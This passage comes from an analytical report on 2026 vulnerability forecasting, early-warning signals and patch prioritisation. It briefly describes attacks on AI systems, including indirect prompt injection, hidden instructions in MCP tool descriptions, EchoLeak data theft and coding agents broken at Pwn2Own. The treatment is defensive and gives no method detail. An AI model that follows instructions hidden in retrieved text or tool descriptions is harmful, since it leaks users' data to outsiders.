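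The miss shows that early accuracy is weak evidence that a forecast will hold. The median forecast relied on past publication patterns, and a forecaster who checked it against four months of data would have had no strong reason to abandon it. Within half a year, new search tools and more active issuers had tripled the monthly count.

### What the June revision got wrong

In June, FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The figure almost certainly comes from Gamblin's update, which projected 65,632 and contains the same overshoot figures that Salivio attributes to FIRST. Gamblin had retrained an exponential smoothing model on daily counts from January 2020 to 30 April 2026.

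According to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), the CVE total passed 66,000 in mid-September. DefectDojo sells vulnerability management software, but Epoch AI's counts give the same date. By 21 November, the total was 53% above the revised forecast.

| Month of 2026 | Revised forecast | Actual (Epoch AI) | Miss as a share of the actual count |
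|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 22.0% |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 29.6% |
| July | 5,761 | 9,757 | 41.0% |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 55.1% |
| September | 5,736 | 14,924 | 61.6% |
| October | 5,784 | 17,004 | 66.0% |

The retrained model's MAPE over these six months is 45.9%, an improvement on the 63.5% that the original monthly series would have scored. But repeating April's count every month, a rule forecasters call a naive benchmark, would have scored 44.9%, so the retrained model added no accuracy over that benchmark in this period.

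The revision corrected the level of the forecast but hardly changed its slope. Its highest monthly value was 6,143, for December, but the list had already exceeded that in May. FIRST's June figure was out of date when it appeared because it used data only through April, although a complete count for May was available.

Extrapolating the counts with a different method would not have made the forecast accurate, because the data did not yet show the faster growth that followed. From January to April 2026, the monthly count grew by an average of 9.7% a month. If that pace had continued, October would have had about 9,900 records, only 58% of the actual number. Growth from April to October instead averaged 20% a month.

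Gamblin had warned that his model assumed no change in how issuers publish. He specifically noted that GitHub's backfill might run out or VulnCheck's output might level off, either of which would have made the forecast too high. He also wrote that AI-assisted auditing would become structurally significant in the second half of the year. That warning proved more important, but a model trained only on past counts could not account for it.

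In late July, Business Standard reported 45,207 flaws in the NVD so far and wrote that 2026 was on pace to roughly double the previous year's total. Continuing at the same average daily rate would have produced only about 80,000, so doubling required the rate to rise. Business Standard's estimate was much closer to the outcome than the June revision, partly because three more months of data were available.

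### Was the interval right?

On 21 November, the year's total was still inside FIRST's February forecast interval, 16,745 records below the upper bound of 117,673. November's records had arrived at about 576 a day. At that rate, the total would pass the upper bound around 20 December and end the year near 124,000. For the total to stay inside the interval, publication would have to slow by 27% for the rest of the year. Holidays can slow publication, but December was the busiest month of 2025.

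Even if the outcome fell just outside FIRST's interval, the interval would have performed much better than the median forecast. Analysts can measure an interval's performance with the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest bound. Lower scores are better. If the year ends at 124,000, FIRST's interval will score about 214,000. An interval from 50,000 to 70,000 would look far more useful in February but would score about 1.1 million.

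A wide forecast interval is hard to plan around. Leverett told Computer Weekly that the difference between preparing for 30,000 vulnerabilities and preparing for 100,000 "is not merely operational, it's strategic". FIRST's interval runs from almost exactly 30,000 to well beyond 100,000, so it gave security teams a good reason to prepare for a very heavy year but didn't help them decide how many people to hire.

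One year can't show whether FIRST's 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes. Even a correct interval misses about one year in ten, and a poor one may contain the outcome by luck. FIRST planned to publish quarterly updates, which allow more tests, but a single surge can cause misses in several quarters. A run of misses in 2026 would therefore be closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

FIRST's median forecast falls from 59,427 in 2026 to 51,018 in 2027, then rises to 53,289 in 2028, while the upper bound reaches nearly 193,000. FIRST calls this "continued growth", but both later medians are below the one for 2026. The model may treat part of the expected rise in 2026 as temporary and return to an older trend. To match the 2027 median, the monthly average would have to fall to about 4,250, a quarter of October's count. Planning for 2027 requires a forecast that includes data from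 the second half of 2026.

FIRST's view of the uncertainty for 2026 has changed considerably since an older forecast. BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* gave FIRST's minimum for 2026 as 51,299, but the February interval started more than 21,000 lower. The old minimum has held so far because the count was higher than expected, but that doesn't make it a better estimate of how low the count could have gone.

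### Forecasts for AI vulnerabilities

Trend Micro expected between 2,800 and 3,600 AI vulnerabilities in the CVE list in 2026, a rise of 31% to 69% from the 2,130 it counted for 2025. It also gave ranges for six of its eight overlapping categories.

| Category | Forecast for 2026 | Expected change | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 1,000–1,300 | +10% to +43% | +21.6% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 900–1,300 | +19% to +72% | +80.4% |
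| Machine-learning frameworks | 550–750 | +14% to +56% | +52.2% |
| AI model security | 400–600 | +15% to +73% | +76.1% |
| Agentic AI | 350–550 | +33% to +109% | +255.4% |
| MCP servers | 180–280 | +89% to +195% | From 0 to 95 |

Trend Micro bases the forecast on the rapid adoption of agents, the expansion of language-model software and the continued exposure of AI infrastructure. These are reasons to expect a rise, but they don't determine its size. Trend Micro gives no formula for the forecast and no probability for the range, so it is unclear how seriously a count of 4,000 would undermine it. Trend Micro also writes that the acceleration will "intensify even further", yet in three categories even the top of the range is below the previous year's growth rate.

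Simple extrapolation gives a similar range. Adding 2025's increase of 547 to the latest count gives 2,677 for 2026, and repeating 2025's growth rate gives 2,866. The average growth rate since 2018 gives about 3,040, and the average since 2023 gives about 3,740. The published range is therefore roughly as wide as the range produced by starting the trend in different years.

Trend Micro's own counts show how unreliable such rules are. If an analyst had predicted the next year's count at the end of each year by repeating the latest growth rate, the prediction for 2024 would have been 842, which is 47% below the actual count of 1,583. The prediction for 2025 would have been 3,621, which is 70% above the actual count of 2,130. This kind of test, which uses only the data available at each earlier date, is called a backtest. It is a much stricter check than drawing a curve through all the points.

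The series has only eight annual counts, which Trend Micro divides into three phases, dominated in turn by hardware flaws, framework audits and language-model applications. Only two of the counts belong to the latest phase. Monthly counts would add data points but still cover the same three phases. There is no earlier growth rate for MCP servers, so the range of 180 to 280 is largely a judgement.

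Testing Trend Micro's 2026 forecast directly would require its own count for the year, made by the same process. Indirect evidence suggests that the forecast range was too low. If AI vulnerabilities had kept their 4.42% share of the CVE list, there would have been about 4,460 by 21 November. Their share would have had to fall below 3.6% for the total to stay at or below 3,600, the top of the range. Kaspersky's quarterly count rose tenfold between late 2025 and mid-2026, and Google's monthly average rose almost fourfold. Their definitions differ too much from Trend Micro's to settle the question, but both increases suggest faster growth than Trend Micro expected.

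Trend Micro also suggested that AI vulnerabilities could exceed 5% of all CVEs in 2026. Given its forecast range for the number of AI vulnerabilities, that could happen only if the year's total stayed below 72,000 CVEs. The total passed that level around the beginning of October, so the two predictions can no longer both come true.

Changes in what counts as an AI vulnerability add an error that no forecasting model can remove. Developers will release products in 2027 that don't fit any of the eight categories. If Trend Micro adds keywords to find their flaws, the count will include flaws that the forecast didn't cover, and if it keeps the old keywords, it will miss part of the AI software then in use. A newer language model may also accept different records when it checks the matches. A forecaster can reduce the problem by storing the keywords, the instructions and the model version with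 the forecast, then counting twice at the end of the year, once under the old rules to test the forecast and once under the new rules to start the next series.

### Adding AI capability to the model

Leverett told Computer Weekly in February that a discussion about emerging technologies, and how they might stretch the range of possible numbers, had made FIRST more comfortable with publishing such a wide interval. In that role, technology influences the forecaster's judgement about the result. A more explicit approach would make AI capability one of the model's inputs. In simplified form:

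log(records this month) = trend + b × (search capability k months ago) + c × (publishing capacity this month)

In this model, b measures how strongly better search tools increase the count, and k is the delay between finding a flaw and publishing its record. The last term covers the people who check reports, write fixes and issue identifiers. Such a model could have produced a higher forecast in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, before the records arrived, but its inputs are hard to measure.

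Announcement dates are a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI marks the Mythos announcement on its chart at 7 April and writes that it coincided with a large jump in reports. But its monthly counts fell from 5,923 records in March to 5,650 in April, and the sustained climb only began in May. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had used the model to find bugs before the announcement, which may have raised the March count. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a cybersecurity version on 7 May. Monthly totals can't separate the effects of three releases in a month.

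A better measure would be how often a model finds flaws in code it has not seen before, tested repeatedly under the same conditions. Forecasters would also need to know how many people could use the model and what a search cost. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners, so its effect depended on their code and staff as well as its ability. Price matters because a cheap model can search many more projects. DefectDojo writes that a model about 600 times cheaper found the same prominent flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. If that is typical, a count of frontier models would miss much of the increase in searching.

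More findings don't automatically become more records. Help Net Security's June article describes human capacity as the bottleneck, because people have to verify the flaws and coordinate the fixes, and notes that a fall in the published count often means people were on holiday or ill. Microsoft's figures may reflect such a limit. It disclosed 642 flaws in July and about 1,000 or more in each of the three months to November. The levelling off could also mean that the first searches had found the easiest flaws. To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster would need to know how many reports are waiting for an answer.

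Reporting procedures also change. On 26 October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub instead of through the private channel. According to Cornelißen, over 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity. If other projects do the same, the delay between discovery and publication will shrink, and anyone using a model with a fixed k would wrongly attribute the earlier publication to better search tools.

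Testing the model will be harder than fitting it, because the 2026 surge is the only one of its kind. Almost anything that rose steadily after April will appear to explain the count. CrowdStrike's share price, for example, rose by about 124% between 7 April and late November, according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). An equation that included it might fit the monthly totals well, although investors were reacting to the surge rather than causing it.

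To test a forecasting model convincingly, the forecaster would fix the capability measure and the delay in advance, then predict months the model has not seen. Each forecast should use only the capability scores available at the time, because later tests may revise them. The model would have to beat both an ordinary smoothing model and a forecast that repeats the last month's figure. Comparing issuers would provide further evidence. If AI search drives the growth, suppliers that gained early access to a new AI model should show a rise before similar suppliers that gained it later. But early access went to companies with large security teams, so the comparison would have to account for differences in staff.

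Even with a successful model, a forecaster predicting the CVE total for 2028 would first have to predict how capable and how cheap search tools will be that year, and the error in that prediction would carry over into the total. Publishing several conditional forecasts would be more honest, for instance one in which search tools stop improving and another in which they improve as fast as in 2026. For AI vulnerabilities, each forecast would also need an assumption about how much new AI software will be released, since better AI models help people both to search existing code and to write more of it.

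## What gives early warning of a new kind of attack?

Forecasting formulas need past counts, and a new kind of attack has none. Trend Micro found 95 CVE records for MCP servers in 2025 and none in 2024. Smoothing the 2024 figures would have forecast zero for any α, because a weighted average of zeros is zero.

The forecast would have been too low even if it had allowed for chance. Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November 2024, so the count of zero covers only about five weeks. If records arrive independently at a steady rate, an average of three per five weeks still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none. A cautious analyst could therefore have set an upper limit of about 30 records a year. The actual count was three times that, because the rate rose as developers kept publishing new servers.

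Classification schemes also lag behind new attacks. Prompt injection had a name in September 2022, but the CWE had no type for it until after July 2024. Suppliers had to file earlier cases under more general types, so prompt injection first appears in a chart by weakness type at least 22 months after it was named.

Analysts look for events that tend to come before a run of vulnerability records. A research paper or public demonstration shows that an attack can work under the conditions tested. Bug-bounty submissions and contest categories indicate where researchers are looking and what sponsors will pay for. A first CVE record ties the attack to a named product, and a first exploitation shows that somebody found the attack worth using. The spread of a new technology increases what an attacker could gain from a flaw in it, though it doesn't reveal one.

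### Two timelines

Prompt injection and MCP servers went through these stages at very different speeds.

| Case | Date | Event | Months since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | Programmer Simon Willison names the attack after public demonstrations | – |
| | February 2023 | Kai Greshake and colleagues publish the first paper on indirect injection, in which the instructions are in material the model retrieves | 5 |
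| | April 2023 | A CVE record describes prompt injection in LangChain, a framework for language-model applications | 2 |
| | June 2025 | Microsoft and the finders disclose EchoLeak | 26 |
| MCP servers | November 2024 | Anthropic releases the protocol | – |
| | April 2025 | Invariant Labs demonstrates hidden instructions in a tool's description | 5 |
| | June 2025 | A CVE record describes a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers | 2 |
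| | September 2025 | Koi Security reports a malicious server that copied users' emails to an outsider | 3 |
| | December 2025 | Trend Micro's count for the year ends at 95 | 3 |

Earlier CVE records may exist for both cases, so the table may overstate the time to the first one.

The paper on indirect injection described the danger 28 months before EchoLeak. Much of that delay was probably the time companies took to connect assistants to email and private documents. Researchers discovered EchoLeak, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers. There is no agreed date for the first criminal use of prompt injection.

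The most useful warning for a new product may be an attack technique that already works on something similar. A malicious MCP server appeared ten months after the protocol's release, and attackers could mostly reuse known methods. Most recorded MCP flaws involve command or code injection, which is decades old, and the hidden instructions in tool descriptions are a form of indirect prompt injection. Somebody who had read the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection could have predicted the tool-description attack on the day Anthropic released MCP.

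Two cases are too few to establish a typical lead time. They are also a biased choice, because both warnings came true.

### The Zero Day Initiative's cases

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), Trend Micro's bug bounty programme, buys flaws from outside researchers and reports them to suppliers. Trend Micro calls it a "crucial early-warning system" and counts 35 AI cases, including 15 in NVIDIA products and eight in Tencent products. Eight of the 35 (23%) are critical, compared with 11.1% of the scored AI vulnerabilities in Trend Micro's CVE data.

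Even if the 35 cases were a random sample, the true critical share could be anywhere between about 12% and 39%. But researchers choose which flaws to sell, and they have little reason to spend weeks on one that earns almost nothing. This could explain the high severity even if attackers' aims have not changed. Trend Micro nevertheless concludes that such flaws represent "the cutting edge of adversarial interest".

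One supplier can also dominate a set this small. Two Tencent products, HunyuanVideo and HunyuanDiT, have flaws that score 9.8. The critical share among the 27 non-Tencent cases could be anywhere from zero to 22%, depending on how many of the other Tencent cases are critical. Trend Micro suggests that Western databases may underrepresent Chinese AI platforms, which is possible, but a single researcher interested in Tencent could also have produced all eight of its cases. The full set is more useful for choosing which products to examine than for calculating percentages.

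Growth in submissions is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect researchers' use of AI rather than new kinds of attack. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that Dustin Childs of ZDI told a security news site that submissions had risen 450% in a year. He attributed the surge at Pwn2Own, ZDI's hacking contest, to researchers using AI. ZDI now uses AI agents to filter out poor reports, so an analyst there reads 20 cases instead of 1,000. Anyone looking for new kinds of attack should count the reports that pass this filter, and separate reports about AI products from reports of flaws that AI found in other products.

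### What contestants attacked at Pwn2Own

At Pwn2Own, contestants attack fully updated products in front of judges, and the Zero Day Initiative reports the flaws to the vendors. The contest added its first AI category in Berlin in May 2025. Childs (2025) promised in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* that the category would go "well beyond just prompt injections" and required contestants to run their own code on the target. The six targets were databases, frameworks and development kits used to run models.

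That category accounted for seven of the event's 28 new flaws (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025). Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin* counts twelve attempts, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) puts the AI prizes at $140,000. For 2026, the organisers split the category into AI databases, coding agents, local inference (programs for running models on one's own computers) and NVIDIA products. The 2026 figures below for AI attempts and prizes are sums of the daily results in Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

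| | Berlin 2025 | Berlin 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI categories | 1 | 4 |
| AI targets on offer | 6 | 13 |
| Attempts on AI targets | 12 | 26 |
| Prize money for AI targets | $140,000 | About $496,000 |
| AI share of all prize money | 13% | About 38% |
| New flaws in all categories | 28 | 47 |

The number of attempts and the number of targets both roughly doubled, so the increase in attempts is not evidence that AI products became easier to attack. Of the 26 attempts in 2026, 23 succeeded. Nine of these, including all four against Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop, relied at least partly on a flaw that the supplier or the organisers already knew about, which the contest calls a collision. Collisions don't add to the count of new flaws, but they deserve attention because if several teams find the same flaw within a few months, an attacker could probably find it too.

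Weaknesses shared by several products are more informative than total vulnerability counts. TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, to the same two causes. The agents use developer tools with more power than is safe, and they ask users to approve risks that users may not be able to judge. Finding the same problem at three suppliers suggests a new class of flaw more strongly than finding three flaws in one product, which may only reflect a careless programmer.

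TrendAI goes too far in a second article when it writes that every AI product that was successfully attacked failed because it trusted outside input unconditionally. Its staff attended only some of the disclosures, and the daily results list familiar programming mistakes: an integer overflow and a race condition in Chroma, a database for AI applications, and a use-after-free error in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

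### How the rules shape the sample

What contestants demonstrate depends largely on what the organisers pay for. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) rules out jailbreaks that cross no security boundary and attacks that work only when a coding agent is in an unsafe mode. It also excludes flaws in how NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge, which converts models between formats, loads pickle files. The CVE list omits most jailbreaks too, so if contest results and CVE counts both show few jailbreaks, that is only weak evidence that jailbreaks don't matter.

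Sponsors influence the target list. NVIDIA sponsored the 2026 event and brought its own category of products, according to TrendAI (2026). Seven of the 26 AI attempts targeted those products.

Prizes also fall with each round. The first team to break Codex earned $40,000, and a later one earned $20,000 for another new flaw. This gives contestants a reason to spread out over several products, so the number of attacks on one product is a poor measure of its weakness. TrendAI adds that frequent updates make a product less attractive to attack, because a new version can ruin weeks of work. Contestants made only one attempt on Ollama, a program for running models locally, although many copies are reachable from the internet.

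In 2026, venue space and the schedule also limited how many entries the contest could take. ZDI received nearly 100 entries in the last 72 hours of registration and turned away researchers with working attacks, which it had never done before. One group had 86 flaws ready in AI and container software, according to a community tally that Security Point Break had not verified. If the tally is right, that group alone had almost twice as many flaws as the whole contest produced.

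The organisers then changed the entry rules. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) limited the October event in Cork to 80 entries and required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, with up to ten places for newcomers. This probably improves the average quality of entries, but it could exclude outsiders with unfamiliar techniques, who matter most for early warning.

On the first day in Cork, contestants again broke LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models, and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) also reports that an attack combining five flaws succeeded against Oracle's AI database, which had withstood the only attempt against it in May. Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen* reports a final total of 98 flaws across all categories. This is more than double Berlin's 47, but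 the targets included phones and printers, and one entry against a lighting hub used seven flaws.

### Have the signals predicted attacks?

Contest results arrive before CVE records. TrendAI names two flaws from the Berlin 2025 contest, one in the database Redis and one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. The CVE record for the Redis flaw appeared in October 2025, about five months after the contest, and the record for the NVIDIA flaw appeared in July, about two months after. The public results named the products but did not describe the flaws in detail, so people following the contest could restrict access to the products but not repair them.

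Predicting attacks is harder. The clearest success was in ordinary software, where attackers later used the SharePoint flaws that contestants had demonstrated at the 2025 contest in Berlin. But at least eight of the 11 AI-related flaws in the KEV catalogue by mid-August 2026 are in Langflow, Ray or n8n, none of which was among the ten AI products that contestants attacked at the 2026 contest in Berlin.

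The contest also missed EchoLeak. The 2025 rules, published less than four months before the disclosure, required code execution, but EchoLeak stole data without running any code. In March 2026, nine months after the disclosure, the organisers added a $50,000 bonus for making Microsoft's Copilot leak data or carry out actions. Nobody in the published results claimed the bonus, perhaps because contestants also had to break an Office program.

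Some warnings are not followed by a wave of attacks for years, if ever. Researchers demonstrated the altered stop sign in 2017, but no wave of attacks on traffic has followed. In 2024, Colter and colleagues passed on a warning about malware hidden in a model's weights, after researchers had concealed ransomware in an image-recognition model. Hidden malware does not stand out as a group in later counts of AI vulnerabilities. Attackers may prefer ordinary malicious files, which are easier to make, but hidden malware would also be difficult to count.

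Adding a new category to a contest does not always bring more findings. In 2025, organisers introduced attacks on phones through the USB port, and nobody entered. They also added WhatsApp as a target and received no working attack.

Other attacks arrive with almost no public warning. The first ShadowRay attacks probably began around September 2023, seven months before Oligo Security published its findings. An analyst who waited for the CVE record in late November would have been more than two months late. The order of stages in the two timelines is therefore a sensible expectation, but it doesn't always hold.

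Attacks on ordinary software can also give early warning of attacks on AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP had begun to target AI software and the packages it depends on. The intruders then tried to move into the victims' wider networks, in some cases for ransomware or extortion. Poisoned packages were already a problem in ordinary software, so security teams had good reason to expect them in AI software without any paper about AI.

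Nobody appears to have published a hit rate for these signals. To measure one, a team would have to write down its warnings in advance, define what counts as an attack, and set a date for checking. Suppose a team records 20 warnings. After two years, six have come true, and four other new kinds of attack have appeared without warning. Then 30% of the warnings were right, and the team foresaw 60% of the new kinds of attack. With only 20 warnings, the true share of warnings that come true could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

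Acting on a warning makes its accuracy harder to measure. If a supplier repairs a flaw because a contest exposed it, and attackers never use the flaw, the warning looks like a false alarm even though it prevented harm. A fair test would record whether anyone acted on each warning and treat those cases separately.

### A simple watch list

A watch list should take little effort to maintain, because its hit rate is unknown. Each item needs a signal, a threshold that anybody can check, one responsible person, a review date and a rule for dropping it. When a signal crosses its threshold, the response should be small, such as a two-day test. The following example is for the vendor of the furniture shop's assistant.

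| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Next review | Drop the item when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of instructions hidden in text that strangers can write | One works on a product with similar permissions | Lead engineer | 1 March 2027 | The assistant no longer reads strangers' text |
| Spread of MCP servers inside the company | A server gets access to customer data | Platform manager | 1 February 2027 | The company has removed all MCP servers |
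| Contest attacks on coding agents | Two suppliers' products have the same kind of flaw | Head of development | After the next Pwn2Own, planned for early 2027 | The company's programmers stop using such agents |
| Malicious packages aimed at AI developers | One appears among the assistant's dependencies | Build engineer | 1 February 2027 | Two years pass without a confirmed case anywhere |

The threshold for coding agents has already been crossed, because TrendAI found common causes in three suppliers' products in May 2026. The head of development should therefore test the company's own agents now, then set a new threshold, such as the first confirmed theft through one of them.

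Three of the four drop rules depend on the company's own systems rather than the warning's age. A rule that dropped every research warning after two years would have removed indirect prompt injection in February 2025, four months before EchoLeak. Age is a better reason for dropping the last item because that item is based on real attacks, and a long period without new cases after several known ones suggests that attackers have moved on.

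The vendor should keep a separate list of dropped items, with the date and reason each was dropped. If an attack later matches one, the owner records a miss. A company with four items would need many years to estimate a hit rate, but an industry group could do it sooner if its members wrote their thresholds in the same form and pooled the results.

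## How does the analysis set priorities and security plans?

About 17,000 vulnerability records appeared in October 2026, and few organisations can examine them all. Security teams therefore filter for the flaws that can't wait for the next routine update. Gamblin counts a flaw as urgent if it is in the KEV catalogue or if its EPSS score, the estimated probability of an exploitation attempt within 30 days, is above 10%.

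Gamblin applied this filter to records from GitHub and VulnCheck, the two issuers behind most of the unexpected growth in early 2026, and projected the results for May to December. He expected 47 of GitHub's 7,773 records and 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027 to be urgent, a total of 69 out of 10,800 (0.64%).

The projection is probably too low. Gamblin took the EPSS scores and the catalogue as they stood on 1 May, so a record from late April had only a few days to qualify. CVE-2025-68613, the flaw in the workflow program n8n, passed the 10% threshold only after its first week. FIRST's test showed that the threshold misses many of the flaws that attackers try to exploit. Gamblin also describes the remaining records as mostly low-severity, but the filter doesn't check severity.

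The filter needs both of its conditions. On 27 September 2026, 26% of the entries in CISA's catalogue had an EPSS score below 10%, according to figures from GCVE, a vulnerability database that compares catalogues of exploited flaws. A team that relied on EPSS alone would have missed those entries. If it had relied only on the catalogue, it would have waited until March to act on the n8n flaw.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws, and sooner?

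Leaving most flaws for routine updates is riskier if attackers exploit more of them or start sooner. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in that period. Cornelißen reports that the year's total had reached 1,363 by mid-November, still about 1.4%.

The share has been stable only within 2026. It was 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), 1.9% in the first half of 2025. But the number of exploited flaws has grown. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 for all of 2025, so the 2026 figure of 1,363 was already 54% higher with six weeks of the year left. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, 868 of those came after June, at more than twice the monthly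 pace of the first half.

A fall in the share of published flaws that are exploited doesn't show that software has become safer. The maintainers of Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, refuse to calculate this share. They argue that published records grew partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue identifiers, and that this did not add to the catalogues of exploited flaws. The second claim is too strong, because VulnCheck links a rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began assigning many more identifiers to WordPress plugins, and VulnCheck itself issued the identifiers for 34 of the 495 flaws.

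The two numbers also cover different sets of flaws, because attackers often use old ones. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1%. That is less than half of VulnCheck's 884 for that year. The number of exploited flaws is more useful for planning than the share, because each exploited flaw in an organisation's own products may require an emergency repair.

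AI-found vulnerabilities do not yet need their own priority. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent discoveries.

The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities faster is mixed. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but the breakdown shows a less dramatic change.

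| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share exploited within a month hardly changed, at 38.0% and 38.6%. The median fell mainly because a smaller proportion of the exploited flaws were more than a year old. The surge in publications may explain part of this, because it gave attackers a larger number of recent flaws to choose from. That would lower the median even if each flaw took as long to exploit as before.

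VulnCheck has measured an even shorter delay since the summer, according to the French technology site Clubic (2026). In one case, somebody tried to exploit flaws in a refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the NVD. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks for which a public demonstration existed began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. That figure covers only attacks that took place, so it doesn't mean that 88% of demonstrated flaws are attacked within two days.

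A median is a poor basis for a deadline. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, puts the median time from publication to a listing in CISA's catalogue at 5.0 days, down from 8.5, while GCVE's median for the whole catalogue is 246 days. Rapid7 probably looked only at recently published flaws. Neither figure helps with the 23% of flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication, for which a team has to rely on limiting what outsiders can reach and what an intruder can do.

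### Counting the additions to the KEV catalogue

Published counts of CISA's additions to its catalogue in 2026 differ. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) gives 283 by early November, up from 245 in all of 2025. About a week later, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026 were in the catalogue.

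Older flaws may account for the difference if Krebs counted only flaws with identifiers from 2026. According to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*, about a third of each year's additions had been known for a year or longer. Excluding a third of 283 leaves 189, which is close to Krebs's figure.

Downloading CISA's catalogue and counting the entries directly is safer. Counting entries by the date they were added gives the number of new emergencies. Calculating the share of this year's flaws that made the list requires leaving out flaws from earlier years. The catalogue's size supports NDTV's count. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025 and, in GCVE's copy, 1,726 on 27 September, an increase of 242. If the pace up to early November continues, CISA will add about 334 flaws in 2026, 36% more than in 2025.

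### CISA's new deadlines

Until June 2026, US federal agencies had largely uniform deadlines for fixing security flaws. Automox, which sells patching software, summarises them as 15 days for flaws in internet-facing systems and roughly two weeks for anything in the KEV catalogue. CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced both rules. CISA wants agencies to concentrate on the highest risks instead of treating all flaws and systems equally, partly because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

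The deadline now depends on the answers to four questions. CISA publishes the answers to three of them for every CVE identifier, and each agency has to work out the fourth, its own exposure. All four questions are harder to apply to an AI assistant.

| CISA's question | Who answers it | Complication for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public reach the vulnerable system? | The agency | A stranger's text may reach a model on a private network |
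| Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? | CISA | Many weaknesses have no CVE identifier |
| Can an attacker automate every step? | CISA | Posting a malicious review is easy to automate, but a customer may still have to ask a question |
| Does the attacker gain partial or total control? | CISA | An assistant can leak data while its server stays under the owner's control |

CISA still requires agencies to repair flaws within a prescribed time. Clubic writes that it has abandoned fixed deadlines, but that is true only of the uniform ones. SIRP's *KEV Browser*, a copy of the catalogue, shows the difference between the tiers. On 20 August, CISA added two flaws in the same product, TrueConf Server, with deadlines of three days for one and 14 for the other. In November, Hackaday reports, it gave agencies three days to repair a flaw that attackers were already using in OpenSSH, a program for logging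 in to remote computers.

In some cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because an update closes the original hole but may not disable a stolen password or remove a hidden program.

EPSS is not one of the four variables, so a flaw with an EPSS score of 60% and no KEV listing is urgent under Gamblin's filter but may have a later deadline under CISA's rules. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, so other organisations can combine both approaches. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue's section at CISA, describes the catalogue as a signal to help defenders set priorities and warns against treating it as a checklist of flaws to fix.

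### What the filter misses in AI systems

Attackers have used more flaws in AI products than CISA's catalogue contains. VulnCheck identified 28 in the first half of 2026, while Expel found 11 AI-related entries in the catalogue by mid-August. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable computers as bait, and on them it saw activity against ten of the 28. Attackers who broke into Langflow through CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027 collected access credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue when VulnCheck published its report.

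The gap extends beyond AI. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws of all kinds against its bait computers, and CISA had listed 12 of them. Some of the others could still pass the filter if they had a high EPSS score. Adding VulnCheck's catalogue would catch more, but it has nearly five times as many entries for 2026 as CISA's, so a small team would first have to check which of the listed products it uses.

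A filter built on CVE identifiers also excludes malicious packages. The security company Mondoo (2026) counted 192,742 of them in 2025, four times the number of CVE records, and none has a CVE identifier. Nearly three-quarters date from November, so the yearly total is a poor guide to a normal month. Still, a company whose programmers install AI libraries every week needs a separate check for these packages, because a CVE-only scanner won't find them.

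Jailbreaks and most flaws on suppliers' own servers are also missing. Any of these problems may seem "not urgent" only because there is no record to score.

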